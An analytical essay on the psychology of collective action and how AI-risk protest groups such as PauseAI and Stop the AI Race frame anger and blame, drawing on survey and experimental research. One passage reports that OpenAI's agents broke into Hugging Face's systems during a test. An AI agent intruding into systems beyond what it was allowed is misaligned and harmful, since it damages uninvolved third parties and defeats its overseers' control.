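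Experiments suggest that outrage and a sense of group efficacy at least sometimes strengthen people's identification with a group, as EMSICA proposes. Before a group discussion, Thomas and McGarty told some participants that outrage was a desirable response to the problem, and those participants later identified more strongly with the group. Van Zomeren, Leach and Spears found that raising people's sense of group efficacy also strengthened their identification. EMSICA also fitted the data slightly better than SIMCA in a survey of 549 activists and 234 other people about the Chilean uprising of 2019–20, in which protesters formed a new collective identity.

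EMSICA probably better describes how strangers become activists against AI risk, while SIMCA may describe what happens after they join. Emma, the London bartender, was alarmed before she joined Pull the Plug, but she may have learned whom to be angry with after joining. Campaigners may therefore be wrong to wait for people to identify with the movement before trying to anger them.

### Moral conviction

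Someone can protest out of principle without belonging to a wronged group. *Toward a Comprehensive and Potentially Cross-Cultural Model of Why People Engage in Collective Action* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021) therefore added moral conviction to the three earlier predictors. A moral conviction is an attitude that a person holds as a matter of absolute right and wrong rather than preference. The paper's synthesis was much larger than the one behind SIMCA, with 1,235 effects from 403 samples and 123,707 participants.

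The dual chamber model gets its name from a comparison of identity and morality to two chambers of a protester's heart. Each leads to action directly and also increases people's sense of injustice and their belief in the group. All four of these general motives predicted action by advantaged people on behalf of a disadvantaged group. Among more specific motives, felt injustice, politicised identity and moral conviction were the strongest.

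The dual chamber model, which adds morality to SIMCA, better explains why people perceive injustice and believe in their group, but it is no better at predicting who acts. In the supplement to their paper, Agostini and van Zomeren report that both models explained about 27 percent of the differences between people in collective action. The rest had other sources, such as money, free time, friends who protest, or measurement error.

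Moral conviction could matter a good deal in protests against AI risk because, like anger at a reckless driver, it doesn't require that anyone has already been hurt. It can also move people who expect to benefit from AI themselves, if they think it is absolutely wrong to gamble with other people's lives without their consent.

### The gap between words and deeds

It is easier to tell a researcher that you would attend a march than to attend it, which takes an afternoon and could lose you a job or a friendship. In Agostini and van Zomeren's figures, all the predictors except morality correlated more weakly with behaviour than with attitudes and intentions.

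| Predictor | Correlation with behaviour | Correlation with attitudes and intentions |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Injustice | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Efficacy | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The figure for morality and behaviour comes from only 10 effects, compared with at least 48 for each of the others, so it is not good evidence that the link with moral conviction holds up better for behaviour than the other links do. "Behaviour" here includes both past actions that people reported and acts that researchers observed, such as signing a petition. Few of these acts were as demanding as a hunger strike.

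To see what a correlation of 0.25 means, imagine 200 adults, 100 of them angrier than average and 100 calmer. Treat anger as a stand-in for injustice, and suppose that anger and political activity both follow a bell curve. The share of the angrier half who also belong to the more active half is then

½ + arcsin(r) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. For r = 0.25 the answer is 0.58. So 58 of the 100 angrier people are more active than average, and so are 42 of the 100 calmer people. If anger and activity were unrelated, both numbers would be 50. A correlation of 0.39, the figure for attitudes and intentions, would raise the first number to 63.

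Protesting is much rarer than being more active than average. If only the most active tenth of the 200 people protest, then under the same assumptions about 13 of those 20 protesters come from the angrier half and 7 from the calmer half. The angrier people are about twice as likely to protest, but about 87 of the 100 angrier people still would not.

The smaller the share of people who protest, the angrier the crowd will look. If one adult in a hundred marched, far more than have marched against AI in London or San Francisco, about three-quarters of the marchers would come from the angrier half of adults. A reporter at the march might conclude that anger brings people onto the streets, because she would meet mostly angry people and not the far larger number who were equally angry but stayed at home.

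Intentions are still worth measuring. Van Zomeren and his colleagues cite research on Dutch farmers whose stated intentions to join demonstrations and blockades predicted well whether they did so in the following two years. Part of the gap between intention and action may also come from measurement, because someone who meant to protest can miss one march over a sick child or a cancelled train. But a message test that measures only willingness to protest will probably overestimate how many protesters the message can produce.

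### Does a sense of injustice cause people to act?

Most of this research is correlational, so protest may also cause the feelings and beliefs that seem to predict it. People who march together may become angrier, more attached to one another and more confident of winning.

Van Zomeren and colleagues tried to determine whether perceptions of injustice and efficacy lead to protest or result from it. They separated out the studies in which researchers had either changed the predictor or measured it before the action, since these allow some conclusion about causes. The average correlation for injustice was 0.37 in these studies and 0.36 in the rest, and for efficacy it was 0.36 in both. They reasoned that if protest strongly increased people's sense of injustice, the ordinary surveys would have shown higher correlations. This argument is indirect because measuring a belief before the protest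 does not rule out a common cause of both.

The larger synthesis also had few effects that allowed causal conclusions, with 9 of 259 for injustice and 7 of 216 for efficacy. Those for injustice averaged 0.29, with a margin of error from 0.15 to 0.41, and those for efficacy averaged 0.40. These results support a causal effect on collective action broadly defined, but they are too few to estimate how much an organiser could increase march attendance by making people angrier.

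*Testing the anger and the being-moved path to anti-wind farm protest* reports two experiments in which researchers gave people accurate information about wind farm construction, as text in one study (473 participants) and as video in the other (168). Some of the information concerned how fairly the benefits and burdens were shared, and some concerned what people can achieve together. Participants then rated their emotions and what they intended to do.

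Both kinds of information made people angrier. Those who learned about injustice were more willing to punish the people responsible than those who learned about efficacy or received neutral information, and their anger statistically explained at least part of the difference. But people who want to punish a developer don't necessarily join a movement. Acting alone, an angry resident can vote against a councillor or refuse to sell land.

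The researchers also expected that information about collective efficacy would make people feel moved, and that this feeling would draw them into the movement. Neither study supported that path. Like the wildfire experiment, these studies randomly assigned information, not anger. They show that information about unfairness can increase punitive intentions, but anger's role in that effect is inferred statistically. Participants also did not have to act on their intentions.

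Information about efficacy made people angrier, perhaps because people who believe they can change something find it harder to excuse. If the same happens with AI, telling people that campaigners can win would not calm them down.

### Anger, hope and the belief that AI is inevitable

A movement known as 15-M or the *Indignados* ("the indignant") emerged in Spain on 15 May 2011, during the economic crisis, and set up camps in city squares. *Hope and Anger as Mediators Between Collective Action Frames and Participation in Collective Mobilization* (Wlodarczyk, Basabe and colleagues, 2017) draws on interviews with 638 people in and around the camps and at universities that June. About 61 percent had taken part in the protests. The researchers measured actual participation by asking how many days people had spent protesting. They also asked how angry people were about the state of society and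 how hopeful they were that it would improve.

Wlodarczyk and colleagues found that days of participation correlated more strongly with hope (0.33) than with anger (0.21). When they put everything into one model, hope was directly linked to participation, and anger had a small indirect link through hope (0.03). They conclude that hope plays a crucial role, which fits an older argument by Aminzade and McAdam that anger tends to produce individual resistance until it is combined with hope.

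Anger may have seemed to influence participation less than it did because almost everyone was angry. The average rating was 6.46 on a scale from 1 to 7, even though more than a third of those interviewed had stayed out of the protests. Anger that common could do little to distinguish participants from bystanders, although the movement might never have started without it. Hope averaged 4.80, which left much more room for people's ratings to differ. The survey also took place after the camps had formed, so time there may have made people hopeful.

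The philosopher Sara Ahmed, whom the Spanish team cites, wrote that "hope is what allows us to feel that what angers us is not inevitable". Many people think advanced AI is inevitable. A listener may agree that a company is gambling with her life but see no reason to join a march, because she believes a Chinese laboratory will build the same system if the company stops.

Making a listener angrier may not move them to protest. In samples that measured all three predictors in the social identity model of collective action (injustice, efficacy and identity), injustice and efficacy had a correlation of only 0.12, so people who feel wronged are hardly more likely than others to think they can do anything about it. Anger and efficacy each predicted action separately. An organiser therefore probably has to persuade people that a pause is possible as well as that the companies are to blame. *Being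 Positively Moved by Climate Protest Predicts Peaceful Collective Action* reports a survey in which people who perceived injustice but doubted that collective action worked were more accepting of tactics such as damaging property.

The movement's account of the race can weaken people's belief that protest will work. If no company can stop alone, pressure on any single company may seem pointless. Stop the AI Race's conditional pause avoids part of this problem, because no executive would have to stop alone. When an interviewer raised a collective pause, Demis Hassabis said "I think so", which gives protesters some reason to believe that executives might agree. Whether this makes more people march is an open question.

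Robert Folger, a theorist of relative deprivation, argued that people who are sure of success may also stay at home, because they expect change to come whether or not they protest. Someone who is sure that governments will regulate AI has as little reason to march as someone who is sure they never will.

### Who is "we" when everyone is threatened?

Most of the groups these models are based on had an opponent outside the group. Workers faced an employer, and women faced people and institutions that discriminated against them. Human extinction from AI would kill everyone, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and their families. The group campaigners want to protect therefore includes the people they want to stop, and it is so large that belonging to it does not oblige anyone to do anything in particular.

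In a survey of 203 current or potential activists in the climate group Extinction Rebellion, people who identified with humanity as a whole were more likely to believe that their own participation would make a difference. People who believed this were more likely to identify with Extinction Rebellion, and those who identified with it were more likely to take part. Moral conviction and anger were also linked to taking part through identification with the movement. Concern for humanity may therefore lead to protest, but apparently with the help of a smaller group that a person can join.

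People can agree with a movement's opinions without identifying with its supporters. *Identifying with political actions plays a greater role in predicting collective action* reports three studies of advantaged people, namely Germans without a migration background (326 participants), German men (136) and white British people (184). The researchers asked how strongly participants identified with others who supported the fight against xenophobia, sexism and racism respectively. This identification correlated with willingness to act at 0.60, 0.71 and 0.50. In the last two studies, the researchers also measured identification with people who merely shared an opinion, which correlated with willingness to act at 0.34 and 0.18.

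Feeling solidarity with people who act is already close to wanting to act, which may explain part of the difference. The German participants in the first study were also volunteers recruited through social media, and all three studies measured intentions. But the result fits a movement whose marches remain small. Millions of people could share PauseAI's view of superintelligence without identifying with the marchers. Holly Elmore's remark that people who understand AI safety tend not to like protesting suggests that even those who agree most may see themselves as researchers or advisers rather than protesters.

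Anger could help people form a group identity narrower than humanity as a whole. A warning about extinction puts everyone on the same side, but an accusation against AI companies separates the few people making the decisions from the many who had no say. In EMSICA's terms, people who share outrage at those decisions have the beginnings of a common identity. That identity can also exclude potential allies. The marcher in London who disliked the "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing" shared the organisers' fear but not the identity he felt the crowd was forming, and AI workers who want a pause may hesitate to join a crowd that treats their colleagues as enemies.

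These models may also transfer badly to AI because researchers built them largely by studying people who already suffered a disadvantage or who supported others who did. Someone who fears superintelligence may have lost nothing so far, may use AI every day and would be acting on a forecast. Research on advantaged allies comes closer, because it includes people who protest without being harmed themselves, but the people those allies want to help are already disadvantaged, and the allies can meet them.

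Present harms make it easier to form a group. Illustrators and call-centre workers who fear for their jobs already have colleagues, employers and often a union, much like the farmers and students in the earlier studies. The union leaders behind Irreplaceable can begin with people who already organise together, while PauseAI has to bring together strangers who may have nothing in common except a prediction about AI.

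## Whom do the pause and protest groups blame?

Blaming the same people can give strangers something in common, but the groups that want to pause or stop AI development often disagree about whom to blame. Some blame chief executives, and others blame companies, employees, billionaires or governments. In some documents, they blame nobody in particular and describe a race with bad incentives. Whom they blame matters because each culprit calls for a different demand.

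### Why movements look for a culprit

In *Talking Politics*, Gamson (1992) identified injustice, agency and identity as the three components of frames that support protest. Injustice is moral indignation, which is more emotional than a judgement about what is fair, and it requires "motivated human actors" who carry some of the blame. Agency is much like what psychologists call group efficacy. Identity defines the "we" who will act, usually against a "they" with other interests or values. Gamson warned that without an opponent, the target of a protest tends to remain an abstraction, such as hunger or war. "AI" could easily become a similarly abstract target.

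*Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) describes three tasks for activists. In diagnostic framing, they say what is wrong and who or what is to blame. In prognostic framing, they propose a remedy and a plan for getting it, and in motivational framing, they give people reasons to take part. Some research suggests that the diagnosis narrows the choice of remedy. For example, a campaigner who blames one company for breaking its word will find it hard to present a world treaty as the remedy.

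Benford and Snow disputed Gamson's claim that every collective action frame contains an injustice, since religious and self-help movements often seem to lack one. But they found injustice frames in almost all movements for political or economic change. They also found that people who agree on a danger can disagree bitterly about its cause. In the 1980s, campaigners for nuclear disarmament argued over whether to blame the defence industry, capitalism, runaway technology, moral decline, the United States or the Soviet Union. People can also be angry with someone other than those they blame. Many Dutch farmers in one study blamed the European Union for their troubles but were angry with their own government, or with politics in general.

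In *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?*, Ketelaars (2016) tested whether protesters are more likely to blame the same culprit as the organisers when that culprit is specific. She compared the leaflets and platforms for 29 demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom with the reasons 5,495 participants gave in their own words. When organisers blamed a particular person, party or organisation, about 35 percent of participants named the same culprit. The figure fell to 22 percent for broader groups such as "banks" or "world leaders", and to 13 percent for abstract causes such as "the economic system".

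Ketelaars surveyed only people who were already demonstrating, so her study can't show whether naming a culprit brings people onto the streets. Writing a minister's name on a questionnaire is also easier than explaining a theory of the economy, which may have affected the answers. And more than half of the demonstrations were against austerity, where a government had in fact decided on the cuts. Ketelaars also found that participants repeated arguments about everyday life more often than distant or technical ones (13 versus 7 percent), which is a disadvantage for a movement whose main subject is superintelligence. If campaigners can't make the danger familiar, they have even more reason to name a specific culprit.

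### Executives who will not promise to stop

Trazzi's group makes the mildest accusation. In its invitation to a protest in March, Stop The AI Race (2026) named Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei and made "one demand", the conditional pause. On this account, an executive is to blame for refusing to say that he would pause if the others did, but not for staying in a race that he can't leave on his own.

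Trazzi had first made this request of Demis Hassabis alone, in a hunger-strike statement that *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind* reproduces. Hassabis gave a friendly answer in January, which campaigners then used to press the other executives. For the July march, Stop The AI Race (2026) added a remark by Amodei, who had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if the race were only between himself and Hassabis. The group asked why the executives would not commit to what they had said in public.

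In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Sloan (2026) wrote that he would have stayed away from a march against "AI BAD", but joined this one because somebody could actually meet its demand. He traces the trouble to a system rather than to executives, writing that if people cannot choose to slow down, then a machine god has already taken over the planet, "and it's called the market". Yet he marched behind a demand on individuals, which suggests that protesters can agree on a remedy while disagreeing about who or what is to blame.

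Judging by the list in Financial Express, the placards in July differed in what they blamed. "Survival over profits" accuses companies of greed, "In a race off a cliff no one wins" accuses nobody, and "AI is a weapon of mass destruction" is about the technology itself. Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives at Altman and Amodei. This does not fit his own account well, because he told the same crowd that the companies were unable to stop alone. A march may need more anger than its official argument provokes.

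### A company that broke its word

PauseAI's charge against Google DeepMind in 2025 was closer to an ordinary complaint about a company. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary promises about testing models and being open about the results. In *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025), PauseAI accuses the company of breaking these promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. PauseAI called a protest at the company's London headquarters for 30 June, with the message "Stick to your commitments".

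PauseAI demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside organisations that test each model. The dispute over "deployed" mattered because Google had labelled the March version experimental. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* concluded that Google had broken the spirit of one commitment by publishing its first report almost a month late. It accused Google of explicitly violating another by not saying whether governments had taken part in the tests, even after reporters asked.

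Fortune (2025) reported that sixty British lawmakers signed PauseAI's open letter. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had earlier called any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*. The company later told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute only after the release, according to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*. That answer settled a factual question PauseAI had been pressing, however one interprets the exact wording of the commitments.

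A member of parliament can resent a broken promise without believing that AI will kill anyone, because the wrong has already happened. PauseAI conceded that today's models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction". It objected to the precedent, arguing that if companies can ignore their commitments while the risks are low, nobody will be able to hold them to account when the risks are high.

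However, Google could meet all three demands and keep racing. PauseAI admitted that its ultimate goal was a moratorium, but it asked for much less in the hope that a small victory would make a larger one possible. Such an accusation also has to be exactly right. PauseAI US once organised a protest at OpenAI over the company's revised policy on military use, and wrote in its press release that OpenAI had changed its charter, the company's founding document. OpenAI had changed only its usage policy, which is less serious. Holly Elmore corrected the error, but one of the protesters still accused her of misleading people.

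### People who know the danger and carry on

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, that the companies were "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives". His accusation depended on what the companies knew about the danger, not on any promise they had made. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so they could not claim ignorance.

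His demands were correspondingly large. In the opening statement of his hunger strike, which *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* reproduces, he called on Anthropic's people to stop their "reckless actions" at once, repair the harm already done, do everything they could to end the race and make sure society knew of the danger. He did not make these demands conditional on what rivals did, since someone who is knowingly endangering your family is not excused because others are doing it too.

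Reichstadter combined this charge with a general alarm. The San Francisco Standard (2025) quoted his appeal to "act as if this emergency is real". Benford had noticed a drawback of such language among the disarmament campaigners of the 1980s, who gave each other four kinds of reason to act: the threat was severe, it was urgent, action could work, and action was a duty. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they believed they could succeed, and they made up for it by talking about duty. In his statement, Reichstadter likewise stresses danger and urgency, says little about how a hunger strike would stop a company, and calls ending the race "the responsibility of all of us".

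Stop AI later moved away from that register. Its banners had read "AI Will Kill Us All", but Matthew Hall, who became its leader in late 2025, thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down", as Morgan reported. The group also tried to confront Altman in person. While its members were awaiting trial for blocking OpenAI's doors, an investigator walked on stage at a public event in San Francisco and served him with a subpoena to appear as a witness. Stop AI said that a jury of "normal people" would for the first time be asked about the threat of extinction. The group hoped to use its own members' trial to accuse Altman.

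The charge of knowing recklessness applies most strongly to the people who have been most candid about the risk. A commenter on Reichstadter's statement explained why it made sense to strike outside Anthropic, even though it seemed to be the more careful company. Many of its employees care about safety and would argue about the striker, and Amodei had warned about AI so often that treating the striker harshly would make him look inconsistent. An executive who had always dismissed the risk would be a less promising target. This gives executives a reason to keep quiet about the risk, although the movement wants them to tell the truth.

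Both hunger strikers included ordinary staff in their appeals, which they addressed to "management, directors and employees". Staff are accused of lending their skill, and perhaps their good name, to something they know to be dangerous. Some critics call this "safetywashing", meaning that a company's safety researchers make its race to build AI look responsible. The demand is that staff object from within, speak in public or leave. Stop AI was gentler at a vigil outside San Francisco City Hall in late 2025. Its members deeply disagreed with the work people at the companies had chosen, but prayed for their lives, which they called "sacred and important too".

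A supplier can be complicit in a similar way. In December 2025, PauseAI protested in Amsterdam to urge ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, to stop supplying companies that are developing superintelligence. It also called on the Dutch government to act. Few people are angry with ASML, but a supplier that is hard to replace could slow every AI company at once, which no single AI company can do.

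### Billionaires, and governments that let them

Humans First, an American advocacy group that appeared in early 2026 and has organisers from both the far right and the left, accuses a rich few of taking a power that should belong to everybody. At a meeting in New York, one of the organisers, Jeremy Ornstein, warned that billionaires "will lay their claim to AI" and say that it should not be under public control, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

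The resulting demand is about money in politics. Spitfire News described a pledge for politicians to refuse donations from "Big AI", which the group defines as 11 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir, plus anyone who has invested more than $150 million in them. The organisers chose a district where AI companies were spending millions to keep Alex Bores, a candidate who wants to regulate them, out of Congress. Voters there could see the advertisements, which made this grievance much more immediate than superintelligence.

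The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, makes a similar case with more attention to catastrophe. Its *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) describes a "race to replace" people that concentrates power in "unaccountable institutions and their machines". In the institute's announcement, its president, Anthony Aguirre, spoke of power passing to "a handful of billionaires and their machines". The declaration's demands include independent safety standards and a ban on "undue influence" by AI companies over the rules that govern them.

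Campaigners can make this accusation even if they think AI is perfectly safe. That is useful to the pause groups because people who have never worried about extinction may still resent billionaires. It is also risky because a government could answer Ornstein's complaint by taking over OpenAI and continuing its work at the same speed, which would not address PauseAI's main fear.

Activists blame governments for both complicity and incompetence. When Reichstadter ended his strike, he wrote of the "corrupt and inept governments of this world". Corrupt politicians would have to be exposed or replaced, whereas inept ones might only need to learn. Stuart Russell accused governments of neglect rather than corruption when he told AFP that it was "a total dereliction of duty" to let private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on earth. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* is milder still, saying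 that politicians often do not know enough about the risks, and that those who do may not want to give up the economic and strategic benefits of AI. A group that believes this will spend its time briefing politicians and asking voters to write to them.

Some evidence supports a harsher view. Leading the Future, a network of political funds, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose others. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Transformer reported. Spending on this scale shows that some in the industry are trying to influence the rules, though it is harder to say whether they have succeeded.

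The industry's allies accuse the activists' donors of buying influence too. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then advising President Trump on AI, said that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against the technology (Fortune, 2025). Most of the money he meant came from the effective altruism movement, whose donors give heavily to prevent future catastrophes. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The poll is not evidence that donors caused the gap, since the two countries differ in many other ways. But activists who accuse billionaires of buying politics have to be ready to explain their own funding. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, incubated Humans First. Critics have accused the Center of providing a smokescreen for the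 biggest AI companies, which it disputes.

### A conspiracy, a race or an ideology?

These accusations rest on different ideas of why the companies are building advanced AI. In the statement that ended his hunger strike, Reichstadter called it a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race". He had left Stop AI, which he helped to found, a month before he started the strike, though people often attribute this sort of language to the group. Wynd Kaufmyn, who sits on Stop AI's leadership council, blamed indifference rather than conspiracy, telling Morgan that corporations were running the world and "don't care what happens to people".

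Conspirators cooperate and keep secrets, but the AI companies do little of either. They compete for staff, customers and investment, and their leaders have signed warnings about extinction. A competitive race is nearly the opposite of a conspiracy, because it continues only while the companies fail to cooperate. Reichstadter may have meant only that companies and governments were jointly doing something terrible. But a reader who takes him literally will look for secret meetings and find mostly public statements, and a company can then dismiss the rest of what he says along with the conspiracy claim.

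Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that some people in AI safety still sort companies into "good guys" and "bad guys". He said all frontier companies are in "the same race to the bottom that endangers us all", and he wanted activists to stop making exceptions for companies they like, chiefly those with a reputation for caution. His accusation covers every company and does not depend on any of them having unusual motives. It supports demands for measures that apply to them all, such as a treaty.

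De Simone also compared the industry with Exxon, which he said had knowingly lied about the effects of fossil fuels. The comparison is a useful warning against trusting an industry to describe its own risks, but it fits the AI companies' conduct less well. Oil companies hid what they knew, while the AI companies' leaders announced the danger and carried on. People might find that harder to understand, and a campaigner has to explain why people would build something they say could kill everyone.

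The most detailed answer from the movement's side is *The Compendium* (2024), a long online essay by Connor Leahy, Gabriel Alfour and three co-authors, including Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI. The essay traces the AI race to ideology as well as profit. In its account, "utopists" founded the leading AI companies because they believe superhuman AI will bring a wonderful future and want to build it before somebody less trustworthy does. Big technology companies then provided money and computers in return for influence. The essay also lists accelerationists, who think faster technological progress is nearly always good; a few "zealots", who would welcome AI as humanity's successor; and opportunists, who are involved for the money.

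This account restores the motives that De Simone's leaves out. The accusation against a utopist is arrogance, because he has decided on behalf of billions of others that the gamble is worth taking. He is not a victim of the race, since his own distrust of everyone else drives him to compete. He is not a conspirator either, since he says openly what he wants and probably thinks he is saving people. The accusation is hard to express in a slogan. It also depends on guessing people's motives, and executives whose companies now earn billions might already have stopped being utopists without anyone being able to tell.

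### Is the race a trap without villains?

The main objection to this blame is that the companies are caught in a structure that none of them controls. In a simple game that illustrates the objection, two companies can each race or pause. A company gets 3 points if both pause, 1 if both race, 4 if it races while its rival pauses, and 0 if it pauses alone. Racing gets a company more points whatever its rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both companies therefore race and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3. Kinder chief executives who faced the same payoffs would race too.

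The payoffs may be less harsh than that. A lead is not worth much if the winner loses control of its system, so perhaps racing alone is worth only 2. In this version, mistrust keeps the race going, because a company would prefer to pause if it were sure its rival would too (3 against 2), but would still race if it expected its rival to race (1 against 0).

In both versions, each company does better if both pause than if both race, so each has a reason to promise to pause as long as the other does. If racing alone is worth 4, either company would break that promise whenever it could do so unseen, so the pause needs inspectors. Asking for the promise is a fair test of an executive who says he is trapped in the race. If he is trapped, he should want a way out, and if he refuses to make the promise, something other than the race must explain his refusal.

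Some explanations reflect fairly well on him. He may think that a Chinese company will never make the promise or will cheat on it, and Amodei has defended his speed by pointing to geopolitical adversaries who are building the same technology. His lawyers may worry that a deal between competitors to limit what they make would break competition law. He may not know what would count as "credibly" pausing. Or he may think the race will turn out well, in which case he is not trapped and should defend the race on its merits.

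Blame also looks more reasonable given how the race began. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015, partly so that Google would not control powerful AI alone. A group of its employees later left, over worries about safety among other things, and founded Anthropic. Nobody forced the founders to join the race, and each new company gave the others one more rival to fear, though the founders could say that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. Members of the industry have also spent money opposing politicians who might slow all the companies down together. An executive who says he can't stop alone and then pays to prevent a law that would stop everyone is helping to keep the race going. This does not apply equally to every company, which is a reason to accuse particular people of particular acts.

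Another movement faced a version of this objection. Halfmann and Young, in a passage that Ketelaars quotes, write that before the 1830s American opponents of slavery mostly assumed that Southern slaveholders had "inherited an evil system" and would gradually abolish it. From 1830 abolitionists called slavery a national sin and publicised its horrors, which made it harder to think of slaveholders as good Christians in an unfortunate position. Both groups recognised that the system was real, but the abolitionists judged that people inside it could choose otherwise. However, abolitionists could point to living victims.

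The structural account is most convincing as an argument that removing one bad executive would change little, and least convincing as an excuse for specific acts. Competition may tempt a company to release a model before its safety report is ready, but someone in the company still decides to do it. PauseAI seems to use the structural account to describe the industry in general and to assign blame for particular acts. Its website says people in the companies usually understand the risks and have "strong incentives to focus on capabilities rather than safety", while its protesters at Google DeepMind named the company, a specific promise and a specific month.

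### When the accused agree

Events in 2026 made it easier to accuse the companies, then quickly made it harder. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test OpenAI was running. Campaigners could now point to an intrusion that had already happened and had a victim, unlike the extinction they warn about. The natural charge was negligence, which people could accept without believing in conspiracies, corporate greed or a forecast about superintelligence. But the victim was another technology company, which most people had probably never heard of, and a reader could still blame the agents.

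The same month, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted international coordination to build tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. The newsletter Subtle Reality Shift counted 1,224 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People whom Reichstadter had called reckless were now asking for something close to what Trazzi had gone on hunger strike for. The letter also made it difficult to treat staff as silent accomplices, since so many had signed it.

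In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with him. Trazzi responded within days in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026), announcing the march to San Francisco's City Hall and directing its demand at a new culprit, government. He noted that both men had called for government intervention and that the American government "has yet to answer their calls". Stop the AI Race therefore wanted the mayor and board of supervisors to declare an emergency and enforce a pause on developing frontier models in the city. In Trazzi's explanation, the executives were now waiting for the government to respond, much like the protesters.

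When the people a movement blames agree with it, the movement can shift the blame to whoever is now in the way. There is a good case for doing so, because an executive who asks for regulation cannot pass the law himself. But this also makes the target less clear. Few people believe that a mayor caused the AI race, and a city may not have the power to end it.

Trazzi also maintained the old accusation by distinguishing an expectation from a commitment. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, had written that if systems existed to verify a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Sloan read this as the spirit of the marchers' demand with a few extra clauses. In *Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi responded to such language by saying that chief executives are not bound by what they expect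 to do. He has a point, because a company can revise an expectation without breaking its word. The extra clauses matter too, since the institute expects to slow down only once the verification systems exist. But it also said it would help build them, which would achieve more than a bare promise.

A public commitment might not hold either. PauseAI had accused Google of ignoring commitments it signed at an international summit, so it is slightly odd for the movement to ask the industry for another. The best reason to ask is that breaking a promise is a much clearer wrong than failing to do what activists hoped. If Amodei signed the conditional pause and then kept going after his rivals had stopped, protesters at the next march could show that he had broken his word without explaining the risks of superintelligence.

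Campaigners can also treat an executive's agreement as a confession. Those who accuse executives of knowingly taking a terrible risk can now quote them asking for help to slow down while their companies train the next model. These campaigners would be making Reichstadter's charge with better evidence, but they would also be treating an executive who calls for a slower pace no better than one who never did. That might drive away the employees who signed the letter, whom campaigners need as witnesses. Campaigners who want to keep both the anger and the allies could instead withhold praise until an executive does something that costs him money, such as delaying a model or withdrawing support from politicians who oppose regulation.

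If executives do act, their critics will need to look harder at governments, which showed in 2026 that they had some power over the industry and did not always do what it wanted. According to Fortune, the American administration spent two months restricting some frontier models and selectively releasing others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. Stopping a company from training a model may be harder than keeping a finished one off the market, but officials who can do the latter can hardly say that nobody is able to intervene. Unlike a race, they are also identifiable people who can lose elections.

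## Have messages that aim anger at an industry worked in other campaigns?

Researchers have tested campaign messages that accuse tobacco and soft drink companies of harming people for profit. In the largest of these experiments, an article blaming soft drink companies made readers slightly angrier but, on average, no more willing to campaign. A long advertising campaign against tobacco companies probably helped keep many American teenagers from smoking, though anger may not have been the main reason. Anger worked best for an opposition party in Zimbabwe that wanted its supporters to speak up, but the party compared anger with enthusiasm, not fear.

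### When should anger lead to activism?

In 2007 the communication researcher Monique Mitchell Turner proposed the anger activism model. She argues that anger gives people energy, but that they put it into a cause only if they think they can take the recommended action and that it will work. In *Emotion, Cognition, and Risk Communication*, Turner sorts an audience into four groups by how angry people are and how strongly they hold these two beliefs.

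| | Weak efficacy beliefs | Strong efficacy beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Intense anger | "Angry": they favour the cause but doubt they can change anything | "Activists": they favour the cause and are willing to work for it |
| Little anger | "Disinterested": they neither care much nor expect to have any effect | "Empowered": they feel capable but tend to think the issue unimportant |

Someone who is furious with OpenAI but thinks nothing can stop it belongs in the "angry" group. A veteran of local campaigns who thinks superintelligence is science fiction belongs in the "empowered" group, but she will probably spend her time on something else.

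In SIMCA, anger and efficacy each add to the chance that someone will protest. Turner expects each to strengthen the other's effect, so making a hopeless person angrier should achieve little. Researchers can test for this interaction by checking whether anger has a larger effect on people with strong efficacy beliefs.

Turner also expects an angry message to work only on people who already agree with it, because others will be angry with whoever wrote it. Even among supporters, the target of the anger matters. In her study of advertisements from Maryland's 2006 elections, people who were angrier with the opposing candidate were slightly more likely to say they would vote for the candidate in the advertisement (a correlation of 0.16). Anger about the issues facing the state had almost no correlation with how people said they would vote (−0.02). General anger about AI might do little to help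 a group with a specific demand.

Turner and her colleagues tested the model by giving students an invented article about a university that promised amnesty to anyone who sought help in a drinking emergency, then expelled a student who had done so. In the angrier version, officials "ripped away" his status. Some students also read that they could do "a lot" about it, and others that they could do "little". According to Research Outreach, a magazine that summarises academic work, students who read an article that was both angering and encouraging thought more carefully about the arguments and were more willing to act on their anger.

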